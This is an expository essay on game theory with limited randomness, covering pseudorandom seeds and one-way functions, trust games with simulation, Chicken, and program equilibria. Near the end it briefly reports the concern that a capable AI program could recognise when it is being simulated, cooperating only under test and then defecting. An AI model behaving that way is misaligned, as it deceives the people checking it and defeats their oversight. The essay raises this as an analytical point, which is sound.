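In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players toss a coin to choose between heads and tails, and each expects 0. But over 1,000 rounds they can cooperate 999 times and toss a coin only in the last round. If either player deviates earlier, the other plays "punish" until the end. Deviating earns 6 instead of 3, but the deviator then gets at most −3 in the last round instead of an expected 0, so it loses at least the 3 it gained. If it deviates before round 999, it also loses at least 6 in every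 round in between. Each player needs one random bit for the whole game and averages 2.997 per round.

The same idea works for any game in which every player has some single-round equilibrium that gives it a higher payoff than the others could force it down to. The number of random bits then doesn't depend on the number of rounds. A zero-sum game never meets this condition, because every equilibrium gives each player exactly the payoff that its opponent can hold it to.

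The saving in this example depends on a threat the punisher would not want to carry out, since punishing gives it −3 per round as well. If we require the players to choose best responses after every possible history, they must toss a coin in every round. They must toss one in the last round whatever has happened before, so nothing they do in round 999 can affect round 1,000. They must therefore toss a coin in round 999 too, and so on back to the first round. Hubáček and colleagues point out that credible threats can still save randomness in games where each player has two single-round equilibria with different payoffs.

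### Players with limited time

The majority strategy requires the matcher to count the seeds that fit the play so far. In general this is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Budinich and Fortnow therefore ask what happens if both players must choose their moves in polynomial time. Each strategy is a family of circuits, one for each game length $n$, that take the random bits as input and output all $n$ moves. The circuits' size may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

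They conclude that for every $\delta > 0$, approximate equilibria of an $n$-round game with only $n^\delta$ random bits exist if and only if one-way functions exist. With $\delta = 1/2$, for example, a game of a million rounds would need 1,000 random bits. For every fixed $c$, the gain from switching strategies is smaller than $1/n^c$ once the game is long enough. Cryptographers call such a quantity *negligible*, and call a quantity *noticeable* if it stays above $1/n^c$ for some fixed $c$.

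If one-way functions exist, a secure generator can stretch $n^\delta$ random bits into $n$ moves, and no efficient strategy can win noticeably more than half of its rounds against them. A strategy that did would have to win some particular round, say round 40, noticeably more than half the time. Against coin tosses it would win that round exactly half the time. Playing the strategy against a given list of moves and checking who wins round 40 would therefore help distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is secure.

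Budinich and Fortnow also show that a player with more time than its opponent needs only a fixed multiple of $\log n$ random bits for a game of $n$ rounds, provided that some functions that take exponential time to compute are hard for every circuit below a certain exponential size. Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds and the player has a 50-bit seed, which has about $10^{15}$ possible values. An opponent limited to $n^3$, or $10^9$, steps cannot try them all. The player keeps the seed private and expands it with a generator that is too slow for the opponent to run.

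### From a hidden seed to a prediction

Now suppose that one-way functions don't exist. Hubáček and colleagues show how a player that is even one coin short becomes predictable to an efficient opponent:

1. The mismatcher uses at most $n-1$ random bits. The matcher tosses a fresh coin in each of the $n$ rounds.
2. The record of the game lists both players' moves, which makes $2n$ bits. The players produced it from at most $2n-1$ random bits, so together they have acted as a generator.
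3. Without one-way functions, no generator is secure. Some efficient program can therefore read the record bit by bit and predict one of the next bits noticeably better than chance.
4. No program can predict the matcher's coin tosses, so the advantage must come from predicting the mismatcher's moves.
5. The matcher runs this program during the game. It keeps tossing coins until the program makes a prediction, plays the predicted face in that round, and then goes back to tossing coins.

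For other zero-sum games, Hubáček and colleagues use an algorithm that Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum designed to study impersonation. An impersonator observes someone whose behavior depends on a hidden state and tries to learn enough about that state to predict what they do next. In a repeated game, the hidden state is the opponent's seed. The number of observations the algorithm needs is proportional to the seed's length, so if the seed is much shorter than the game, the algorithm finishes learning before the last round and the player can respond to the predicted move. This requires that the game have no weakly dominant actions. It also requires that no function be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, which is a slightly stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions.

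The guaranteed gain is tiny. In a 1,000-round game of matching pennies, predicting one round with certainty raises the expected number of wins from 500 to 500.5. By contrast, an opponent with unlimited time would win 990 rounds on average against a player with a 20-bit seed.

The proof stops at one round because the learning theorem applies only to records in which the player's moves come from its safe mixed strategy. Once the player starts using predictions, its moves follow a different pattern, and the opponent's program may react, for example by drawing on a part of its seed that has not yet affected its moves. Budinich and Fortnow's proof gives the predictor a fixed advantage in every round, but the theorem they use, which Andrew Yao proved in 1982, provides only a noticeable advantage in some round. That smaller advantage is still enough to rule out their equilibria, which allow only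 negligible gains.

### How much can an efficient predictor win?

Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient player can gain a constant amount per round against a short seed, even in matching pennies. For opponents that don't react to past moves, a theorem that Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 gives a positive answer. It concerns *universal extrapolation*, which *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines for any efficient program that turns random bits into an output. Given an output, an extrapolator picks with nearly equal probability among all the random strings that could have produced it. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that this is possible, at least for infinitely many input lengths, if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

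With an extrapolator, the matcher doesn't need to count seeds. In each round it draws one random seed that fits the play so far and plays the face that this seed produces next. If a share $p$ of the fitting seeds produces the more common face, the guess is right with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. On the +1 and −1 scale, the matcher expects

$$p^2+(1-p)^2-2p(1-p)=(2p-1)^2\;\ge\;1-H(p)$$

points. The mismatcher's moves reveal at most $k$ bits of information over the whole game, so the terms $H(p)$ add up on average to at most $k$. The matcher therefore expects at least $n-k$ points, minus an error that the extrapolator can make as small as $1/n^c$ for any fixed $c$. This is the same guarantee that counting all the seeds gives. If the seed is much shorter than the game, the matcher wins nearly every round.

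This calculation covers all the strategies in Budinich and Fortnow's model, since their circuits fix all $n$ moves in advance, but it doesn't cover a mismatcher that reacts to the matcher's moves. To predict such an opponent, the matcher would have to extrapolate from a record that includes its own earlier moves, which the extrapolator produced. Each round would then need an extrapolator for a program that contains the previous round's extrapolator, and the running time could grow faster than any polynomial. The question may still be open for reactive opponents.

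### Prediction without pseudorandomness

A world without one-way functions is the exact cryptographic version of a world where players can predict each other but cannot act pseudorandomly. The table gives the average payoff that an opponent can secure in matching pennies, where a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1. The opponent faces a player that computes a fixed list of $n$ moves from its random bits. An efficient opponent runs in polynomial time, and the entries in the last column hold at least for infinitely many $n$.

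| Random bits | Opponent with unlimited time | Efficient opponent, one-way functions exist | Efficient opponent, no one-way functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\sqrt n$ | at least $1-1/\sqrt n$ | negligible, if the player uses a secure generator | at least about $1-1/\sqrt n$ |
| $n$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One-way functions matter only when a player has some random bits, but fewer than the game has rounds.

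In that case, the matcher can run the opponent's code on seeds it draws itself, but this only shows how the opponent might have played. The matcher needs to know how the opponent will continue from the actual position. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty et al., 2026) studies the same difference in machine learning. The paper constructs a single random process that is easy to run from the beginning and that approximates, in a certain sense, every process a program can generate within a given polynomial time limit. If one-way functions exist, it is hard to sample how this process continues after a given past. If they don't, an extrapolator can sample continuations of any efficient process.

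A third form of the same condition uses time-limited Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a fixed polynomial number of steps. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that universal extrapolation is infeasible if and only if this length is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient method gets it wrong for at least a small share of random strings. So players can stretch short seeds into unpredictable play exactly when they can't reliably compute this length.

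*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes five hypothetical worlds that Impagliazzo proposed in 1995. Nobody has proved which one we live in. Three of them have no one-way functions. In one of these three, Pessiland, many problems are hard even on average, but nobody can efficiently produce a hard problem together with its solution. This hardness doesn't help in matching pennies, because a player must be able to compute its own move. A proof that Budinich and Fortnow's equilibria exist would also prove that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P differs from NP.

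### When randomness costs more than a fixed move

In these results, a player can use its random bits without penalty until it runs out. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) instead have each player choose a program, and they subtract a penalty for running it from the player's payoff in the game. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the penalty is 1 for a deterministic program and 2 for a program that randomises.

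This game has no Nash equilibrium. Neither player can randomise in equilibrium, because some fixed move does at least as well as any mix against the opponent's strategy, and switching to it avoids the penalty of 1 for randomising. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

Halpern and Pass have the player switch to the move that beats the opponent's most likely one. This works when a deterministic strategy costs 1 and a randomised one costs 2, but if randomising costs only slightly more, the player may need a different move. For example, against an opponent who plays rock 51% of the time and scissors 49%, paper earns only 0.02 on average, while rock earns 0.49. The conclusion still holds however small the extra cost is.

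The larger the penalty for randomising, the more a player can gain by switching to a fixed move. If both players mix evenly and randomising lowers a player's payoff by 0.001 relative to a fixed move, neither can gain more than 0.001 by switching. With Halpern and Pass's penalty, the gain is 1, as much as winning a round. A very small penalty therefore removes the exact equilibrium but leaves an approximate one that players might have little reason to abandon.

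The argument also depends on what the players pay for:

- If randomising costs no more than a fixed move, mixing evenly is an equilibrium again. Halpern and Pass prove more generally that free randomisation guarantees an equilibrium under certain conditions. A computer with a built-in random source may come close to this case, while people find it hard to act randomly.
- If the fixed moves have different costs, a deterministic equilibrium can appear. For example, if paper costs at least 1 more than rock, both players can play rock, because beating rock isn't worth the expense.
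- If a player can toss a coin to decide which deterministic program to use, and pays only for the program, it can mix evenly for the lower price. The result requires players to pay for the coin toss whenever it happens.

Halpern and Pass give a second version that doesn't penalize randomness directly. The first 10,000 steps don't reduce a player's payoff, but further steps do. The players have only fair coins, and no program that always stops after a fixed number of tosses can choose among three moves with exactly equal probability, because no power of 2 is divisible by 3. A program can toss twice, assign one move to each of three results, and start again on the fourth. But it will occasionally run past 10,000 steps, so its expected penalty is slightly larger than that of a program that always plays the same move. This rules out an exact equilibrium, but the difference has no practical importance,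 because the chance that 5,000 pairs of tosses all give the fourth result is about $10^{-3010}$. Matching pennies doesn't have this problem, because one toss is enough.

Limited randomness can be enough when computing a prediction lowers the predictor's payoff. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a tennis player who serves left or right, choosing sides with a program that starts from a short private seed. For each serve, the receiver can either guess the side or decline to guess. A right guess wins 1 point and a wrong guess loses 1. Suppose there are 100 serves and no program the receiver can run guesses right with probability above 0.501. Guessing then earns an expected total of at most 0.2 points. If running such a program takes 1.1 points off the receiver's score, the receiver does better not to guess.

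But this equilibrium requires that the server lose no points for running the generator. Against a receiver who never guesses, the server gets 0 whatever it does, so if running the generator lost it even slightly more points than always serving left, it would always serve left. The receiver could then give up 1.1 points to run a program that always guesses left, and win all 100.

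## When being predictable helps or hurts a player

In a zero-sum game, such as a tennis match, an opponent who knows a player's move can use that knowledge only to the player's disadvantage. In other games, the opponent's best reply may be what the player wants, and the player can gain by making its move easy to predict.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. With the row player's payoff first, the game might look like this:

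| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, with a different driver swerving in each. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight one time in ten and has an expected payoff of −0.1. A driver who swerves gets at least −1, and neither randomizing nor seeing the other driver's move first can guarantee more.

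A program that simulates its opponent and plays the best reply always wins at matching pennies. But in Chicken, it loses to a program whose only instruction is to go straight. The simulator predicts that the other program won't swerve, so it swerves and gets −1, while the other gets 1.

The simulated player's move determines the simulator's reply, so the simulated player in effect chooses an outcome, and the games differ in which outcomes it can choose. A mismatcher can choose between heads-heads and tails-tails, which both give it 0. A driver can choose between swerving while the other goes straight, for −1, and going straight while the other swerves, for 1. To benefit from being predictable, the driver must go straight, since a program that always swerves is just as easy to simulate but gets −1.

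The online essay *My take on higher-order game theory* sorts players by how much predicting they do. In Chicken, a zeroth-order player predicts nothing and swerves because that is its safest move. A first-order player predicts its opponent's move and plays the best reply. A second-order player knows that its opponent reasons this way, so it resolves to go straight, and the opponent foresees this and swerves. Beyond the second order, the essay describes Chicken as a commitment race, in which each player tries to settle its move before the other does. If both go straight because each expects the other to predict this and swerve, both get −10.

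A player can also use a conditional rule to exploit an opponent that predicts its behavior. In the essay's example, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to cooperating with a probability equal to 0.51 times its opponent's probability of cooperating. With Nachbar's payoffs, an opponent that foresees this expects 1 if it always defects and 2.04 if it always cooperates, and no mixture earns it more than always cooperating. If the opponent therefore cooperates, the committed player expects 4.98, almost a point more than from mutual cooperation.

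### Who computes whose decision first

In *Logical Time*, another online essay, Abram Demski offers a way to describe these cases. One computation is logically earlier than another if the other depends on its result. For example, a chess player imagines moving a bishop, loses the imagined game, and decides not to move the bishop. The imagined game is logically earlier than the real one because the real one depends on how it went. Logical order can differ from chronological order. A matcher's program written on Monday is logically later than a mismatcher's program written on Tuesday if the matcher's program runs the mismatcher's during the game.

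A player who predicts another is trying to be logically later. In matching pennies, both players want to be later, and the diagonal argument shows that they can't both be. In Chicken, as Demski points out, a player in a sense wants to be earlier. A player that can simulate its opponent could stay earlier by refusing to look at the result. But this helps only if the other player does look, because if both drivers refuse to look and go straight, they crash.

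Demski calls logical time an informal aid to intuition and advises readers not to take it too seriously. It clearly shows which program comes first when one runs the other, but a player can sometimes predict another without running it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if the hitchhiker is going to pay when they reach town. Once he is safe, the hitchhiker will have no selfish reason to pay, so the driver has to predict whether he will. In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, who predicts the decision from the hitchhiker's face without computing it. Demski's account is that this prediction rests on a much earlier fact, the general connection between people's expressions and their behavior.

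Demski argues that any way of predicting a computation without running it has some chance of failing, so a logically early predictor has to give up some accuracy. Suppose that in Chicken the predictor tries to respond to the other driver's decision, but predicts it wrongly with probability $e$, whatever that decision is. A driver who goes straight expects $(1-e)-10e = 1-11e$, while one who swerves expects $-(1-e)$. The driver therefore does better to go straight if $e$ is below 1/6 and to swerve if it is above 1/6.

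Equilibrium theory raises a different difficulty, because in a Nash equilibrium each move is a best reply to the other, as if each player had moved after the other. Demski leaves open whether logical time can contain such loops or whether they are a flaw in the theory. Logical time may also have more than one dimension. If we order facts by the length of their proofs, a predictor with stronger axioms may have a short proof of what an agent will do, while the agent itself needs a long one. The predictor is then earlier by proof length, but its prediction still depends on the agent's decision. Because its axioms are weaker, the agent would wrongly conclude that it has no influence over the prediction.

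A commenter on the essay asks when agents would have reason to use compatible notions of logical time. This is a practical problem in Chicken, because two drivers who each consider their own decision the earlier one will both go straight.

### The trust game

In these examples, the players don't choose who predicts whom. In the simulation games of Kovařík and colleagues, one player decides whether to simulate the other, and a fee is deducted from its payoff if it does. They mention Parfit's hitchhiker as a variant of their main example, a trust game. The driver would gladly rescue a hitchhiker who will pay, and such a hitchhiker would like the driver to know that he will.

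*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* uses the following version. Bob offers Alice an investment through a program, his robot. If Alice lends it $100,000, the investment makes a profit of $40,000. The robot either cooperates, splitting the profit evenly, or defects and steals the loan. Alice can trust the robot or walk out. She can also pay $2,000 to simulate it first, after which she trusts it if it is going to cooperate and walks out if it isn't. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

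| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate** | 18, 20 | −2, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. If there were any chance that she would trust the robot, Bob would do better to have it defect, and she would then do better to walk out. Both get 0, although both would prefer 20.

In the equilibrium where Alice simulates, both players have to mix, so Bob still sometimes submits a robot that defects. If Alice always simulated, Bob would always submit a robot that cooperates, and Alice could then save the 2 by trusting it without simulating. But if she always did that, Bob would submit a robot that defects. For both to mix, each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent.

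Suppose that Bob submits a defecting robot with probability $d$. The only difference between simulating and trusting blindly is that simulation saves Alice from losing 100 if the robot defects, and costs her 2. She is indifferent when

$$100\,d = 2, \quad\text{so}\quad d = 2\%.$$

Now suppose that Alice trusts blindly with probability $t$ and simulates otherwise. A cooperating robot earns Bob 20 in either case. A defecting robot earns him 100 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it. Bob is indifferent when

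$$100\,t = 20, \quad\text{so}\quad t = 20\%.$$

Alice's expected payoff is $0.98\times 20 - 0.02\times 100 = 17.6$, and Bob's is 20. Without simulation, both would get 0. Alice would also get 0 by walking out, and neither player can gain by switching strategies. Alice loses her loan in 0.4% of cases, when Bob submits a defecting robot and she happens not to check it.

If simulation costs $c$ instead of 2, Bob defects with probability $c/100$ and Alice expects $20-1.2c$, so this equilibrium exists as long as $c$ is below about 16.7. Alice still simulates 80% of the time, however small $c$ is, because her probabilities have to keep Bob indifferent and the cost doesn't affect his payoffs. Lowering the cost helps by making Bob defect less often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the simulator's strategy can stay constant between a finite number of special values of the cost, while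 the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost. In their version of the trust game, cooperation gives each player 25, theft gives Alice −100 and the robot 150, and simulation costs 7. The robot then defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six.

Simulation makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, but the players still need to expect it of each other, so the old outcome also remains possible. If Alice expects the robot to defect at least 90% of the time, simulating it costs her at least as much as she can hope to gain, so she walks out. Bob then has no reason to submit a more cooperative robot, because she will never find out.

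### When the robot can act unpredictably

Alice could foresee the robot's exact move, so this was pure-strategy simulation. Suppose instead that the robot can use a private seed or another source of randomness that Alice can't predict. She then learns only the probability $r$ that it will cooperate, which is called mixed-strategy simulation.

If Bob replaces a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, an Alice who simulates it will still trust it, since she expects $0.99\times20-0.01\times100 = 18.8$ from trusting it. Bob's payoff rises from 20 to 20.8. The same reasoning applies to a robot that cooperates 98% of the time, and so on. At $r = 102/120$, or 85%, Alice expects exactly 2 from trusting the robot, just enough to cover the cost of simulating it.

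Bob can go lower still, because by the time Alice sees the result she has already paid the 2 and can't get it back by walking out. She will trust the robot as long as

$$20\,r - 100\,(1-r) \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad r \ge \tfrac{100}{120} \approx 83.3\%.$$

At this threshold, Bob expects 33.3 if Alice trusts the robot. Alice expects 0 from trusting it, or −2 after subtracting the cost of simulation.

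This rules out every equilibrium in which Alice simulates. If she might simulate, Bob does better with a robot at the threshold than with one that cooperates more often. If the robot cooperates less often than the threshold, Alice walks out after simulating it. In both cases she gets −2, but she could have had 0 by walking out without simulating. She therefore never simulates, so the game is the same as without simulation and both players get 0.

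The argument assumes that Alice always plays a best reply to what she learns and ignores money already spent. Kovařík and colleagues make a similar assumption for pure-strategy simulation and acknowledge that it limits their results. If Alice could commit in advance to trusting only robots that cooperate at least 95% of the time, she would expect 14 from trusting a robot that cooperates exactly 95% of the time, or 12 after paying for the simulation, and Bob would expect 24. A bank that inspects many robots might build a reputation for following such a rule. A single customer with a single robot could not make the threat credible, because refusing to trust a robot that cooperates 90% of the time would mean giving up an expected 8.

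### Partial trust

Unpredictable randomness does less damage if Alice has an option between trusting the robot fully and walking out. For example, she might secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks. She then earns less from a robot that cooperates, but a thief also gets less:

| Payoffs to Alice and Bob | She walks out | She trusts partially | She trusts fully |
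|---|---|---|---|
| **The robot cooperates** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| **The robot defects** | 0, 0 | −25, 25 | −100, 100 |

If the robot cooperates with probability $r$, Alice expects $120r-100$ from full trust and $35r-25$ from partial trust. Full trust is at least as good when

$$r \;\ge\; \tfrac{75}{85} \approx 88.2\%,$$

which the paper prints as 88.3%. Bob now has a reason to stop there. If the robot cooperated slightly less often, a simulating Alice would switch to partial trust, and his expected payoff would drop from 29.4 to about 11.8. At the threshold, Alice expects 5.9 from trusting the robot, so simulation can pay for itself.

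In the equilibrium with a simulation cost of 2, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot but sometimes submits one that always defects. Alice either trusts partially without simulating, or simulates and then chooses between full trust and walking out. Before the cost is subtracted, simulating gains her nothing over partial trust against the 88.2% robot but saves her 25 against the defecting robot. She is therefore indifferent between simulating and trusting partially if Bob submits the defecting robot with probability $2/25$, or 8%.

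Alice must in turn keep Bob indifferent between his robots. If she simulates with probability $s$, the defecting robot earns him $25(1-s)$ and the 88.2% robot earns him $29.4s + 11.8(1-s)$. These are equal when $s$ is $9/29$, or about 31%. Alice's expected payoff is then about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2. Bob could also submit a robot that cooperates 71.4% of the time, the lowest rate at which Alice would still partially trust it if she simulates, but this would earn him only 14.3.

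Both players would do better if Alice could predict the robot's exact move. With pure-strategy simulation, the equilibrium with payoffs of 17.6 and 20 still exists, because partial trust isn't worth using against a robot that defects only 2% of the time.

| Payoffs to Alice and Bob when simulation costs 2 | Alice can predict the exact move | Alice learns only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without partial trust | 17.6, 20 | 0, 0 |
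| With partial trust | 17.6, 20 | 3.4, 17.2 |

The table compares the best equilibria because Alice can also walk out in equilibrium in all four cases. In both games, Bob is worse off if he has a source of randomness that Alice can't predict. He would like to promise not to use it, but if she trusts a robot that always cooperates, he would rather have submitted one that sometimes doesn't. He needs no promise if he has no such source or must hand over the private seed with the code.

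### Which games resemble the trust game

Kovařík and colleagues identify a large class of games in which pure-strategy simulation helps both players. They suppose that the simulated player can publicly commit to a single action and that the simulator then plays a best reply. A game is a *generalised trust game* if the best such commitment gives both players more than any ordinary equilibrium does. In the trust game, Bob would commit to cooperating, and both players would get 20 instead of 0.

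The comparison shows who gains from prediction in the games discussed so far, with the simulated player's payoff listed first:

| | Ordinary equilibrium | Best commitment by the simulated player |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken (mixed equilibrium) | −0.1, −0.1 | 1, −1 |
| Trust game | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |

They prove that in every generalised trust game, simulation introduces an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The theorem also requires that when the simulator has several best replies to an action, the simulated player gets the same payoff from each. The proof generalises the calculation for Alice and Bob. The simulated player usually plays its best commitment and occasionally deviates, while the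 simulator sometimes simulates and otherwise plays its best reply to the commitment. As the reduction in payoff from simulating approaches zero, so does the probability of deviation, and both players' payoffs approach those of the commitment.

In zero-sum games, by contrast, the possibility of simulation never lowers the simulator's equilibrium payoff and never raises the simulated player's, no matter how much simulating reduces the simulator's payoff. In matching pennies, if simulating reduces the matcher's payoff by 0.1, the matcher always simulates and gets 0.9, and the mismatcher gets 0. A fair coin would still guarantee the mismatcher 1/2 against mixed-strategy simulation. Unpredictable randomness therefore raises the simulated player's payoff by 1/2 here, whereas it lowers that player's payoff by 20 in the trust game.

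Simulation can also hurt the simulator, as in Chicken. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a *commitment game*, in which the simulator chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with left whatever the simulator does, so without simulation they play down and left, and the simulator gets 2. But if the column player knows that it will be simulated, it chooses right. The simulator's best reply is then up, which gives the simulator 1 and the column player 2. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the column player chooses right 95% of the time, and the simulator simulates half the time and otherwise plays up. The simulator's expected payoff is then 0.95, less than half of what it gets in the original equilibrium. The original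 equilibrium still exists, so the simulator is worse off only if the players come to expect the new one.

The same is true of Chicken. When simulation has a positive cost, both pure equilibria survive, because nobody gains by simulating a move they already expect. In the mixed equilibrium, the other driver goes straight one time in ten, and knowing the move in advance is worth 0.9, so this equilibrium survives only if simulation costs at least that much. If somebody pays the simulator to simulate, it always does, the other driver always goes straight, and the simulator's preferred equilibrium disappears. Kovařík and colleagues remark that this can even benefit the simulator, because in games like Chicken the mixed equilibrium is worse for both players than either pure one. That is true of some coordination games but not of Chicken itself, where a driver who swerves always expects more against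 an opponent who might also swerve than against one who is certain to go straight.

### When learning the probabilities is enough

With mixed-strategy simulation, being a generalised trust game is no longer enough to guarantee a new equilibrium that is better for both players. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves that this kind of simulation never introduces such an equilibrium if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both. It covers the simple trust game, because the robot's choice matters only after Alice has trusted it.

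The simulated player can pick out one of the simulator's possible moves and respond as harshly as it likes to all the others. The simulator then has no better option than the chosen move, even if that move gives it no more than its pure maximin value. It could guarantee that value without simulating, so simulating never benefits it. Partial trust helps Alice only because the robot can't tell it from full trust. If it could, the theorem would apply, and no equilibrium would be better for both players than Alice walking out.

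When the robot can't tell the difference, simulation helps under two further conditions. First, some form of partial trust must offer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust. In the example, the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. If partial trust risked a loss of 50 instead of 25, Alice would do just as well by tossing a coin to choose between full trust and walking out. Second, Bob must value full trust enough to prefer keeping it over defecting more often.

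Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate before they can trust each other. In the paper's example, the players choose between two projects and get nothing if they choose different ones. Within each project they play a trust game. Without simulation, Alice expects Bob to defect in either project, Bob expects her to walk out, and both opt out at the start and get 1 each. With simulation, there is an equilibrium in which Bob mostly joins the project Alice prefers but sometimes joins the other, which gives her a reason to simulate him that doesn't depend on his defecting outright. If simulating costs 0.9, Alice expects 9 and Bob about 21.7.

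There is no quick test for whether simulation will help in an arbitrary game. Deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation introduces an equilibrium that is better for both players than all the ordinary ones is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every game would also give a fast method for all NP-complete problems. The problem remains NP-hard if we consider only one player's payoff, the total payoff, or the payoff of whichever player is worse off.

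The proof uses the problem of deciding whether $k$ people can be chosen from each of two lists so that everyone in one group knows everyone in the other. It turns each pair of lists into a game. If such groups exist, the game has an ordinary equilibrium that gives both players 1. Otherwise, no ordinary equilibrium gives either player more than 0. In both cases, simulation at cost $c$ adds an equilibrium that gives the simulator $1-c$ and the other player 1. This is an improvement only if the groups don't exist, so determining whether simulation helps also solves the problem about the lists.

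Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for pure-strategy simulation, but also show that most games are easy to solve when simulating lowers a player's payoff only slightly. If the payoffs are random numbers, so that there are no exact ties, a program can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. The games that are hard to solve have carefully chosen payoffs. This result doesn't cover trust games, because walking out gives the same payoffs whatever the robot does, but those games are simple enough to solve by hand.

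### Keeping a password

A player may want others to predict one of its decisions but not another. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people, one of whom can simulate the other, who can start a business together that would pay each of them 100. The simulated partner then protects the profits with a four-letter password, which the simulator can try to guess. A right guess gives the simulator 200 and the partner −10, while a wrong one sends the simulator to jail, for a payoff of −999.

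There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation nobody guesses, and both partners get 100. With pure-strategy simulation, one partner can predict the other's password. If simulating costs 10, the simulator ends up with 190 by stealing the money, instead of 100. The other partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so both players would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

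Mixed-strategy simulation avoids this harm because the simulator learns only that the partner picks the password at random. The later paper adds a password to the partial-trust game to create a case where only mixed-strategy simulation is useful. If Alice can predict Bob's exact choices, he almost always opts out, which leaves both worse off than if she walked out. If she can learn only his probabilities, the two can cooperate as before. Neither form of simulation is therefore better in general.

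This is a serious limitation for a deterministic player, because a player that can't compute anything unpredictable to its opponent can't keep a password from that opponent either. The most useful robot for Bob would decide whether to cooperate by a rule that Alice can foresee, and choose its password with a seed that she doesn't have. But if the robot has a private seed, Bob can also use it in the decision to cooperate, and he has the same reason as before to submit a robot that defects one time in six. To avoid this, he would need a way to keep the seed out of that decision, such as a rule that Alice deals only with robots whose code makes the decision without it. Alice would also have to refuse robots that broke the rule only slightly.

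### What the benefit depends on

In a generalised trust game, a player who cannot randomise unpredictably can be better off for it, provided that a second player knows this and can simulate the first with little effort. Both conditions are hard to meet. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the simulated player may supply fake source code, or change the program after sharing it. They add that as AI systems grow more capable, it may become difficult to keep the program from recognising a simulation. A robot that cooperates only when it detects a test would pass Alice's check and then take her money.

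Bob can lower the cost of simulation by making the robot easier to understand, or by paying part of Alice's expenses. He probably can't make it free, because even if he paid her to simulate, she would be tempted to put less than full effort into the analysis. Cheaper simulation also isn't always better. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which both players opt out if simulation is free or too expensive, and cooperate only when the cost is in between.

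The equilibrium also requires Alice to be unpredictable. She trusts blindly 20% of the time, and if Bob could foresee when, he would submit a defecting robot exactly then. If Alice is a deterministic program that Bob can read before he chooses his robot, she should always simulate. Bob then always submits a cooperating robot, and the payoffs are 18 for Alice and 20 for Bob. Alice gets 0.4 more than in the mixed equilibrium, so here the simulator gains from being predictable too.

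This works because only Alice's program simulates anything. Bob reads that program before the game, and his robot cooperates without running it. If the robot also ran Alice's program before deciding, the two programs could simulate each other forever.

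## Programs that cooperate by running each other

Alice could rely on Bob's robot because only one of the two programs ran the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players need assurance, so each program's move has to depend on the other program. A program can do this by comparing its code with the other program's, running the other program, or proving theorems about it. Running the other program is the simplest method to write, but it's the only one of the three that needs a source of randomness.

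### Program games

In a program game, players submit programs that can read each other's code. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in a 2004 paper, though R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had studied the same kind of game in the 1980s.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version of the game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. These payoffs are the same as if each player chose between taking 1 point for itself and giving 3 points to the other.

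The earliest cooperative program compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program is deterministic and can predict its opponent's move only when the code matches.

Tennenholtz showed that this method can produce a program equilibrium with any payoffs that the players could reach by mixing independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it to. Such results are called *folk theorems*. The programs play the agreed strategies against each other and punish every other program. The agreement need not be fair. For example, one player can cooperate 60% of the time while the other always cooperates, for expected payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8. The second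 player accepts this because it would get no more than 1 with any other program.

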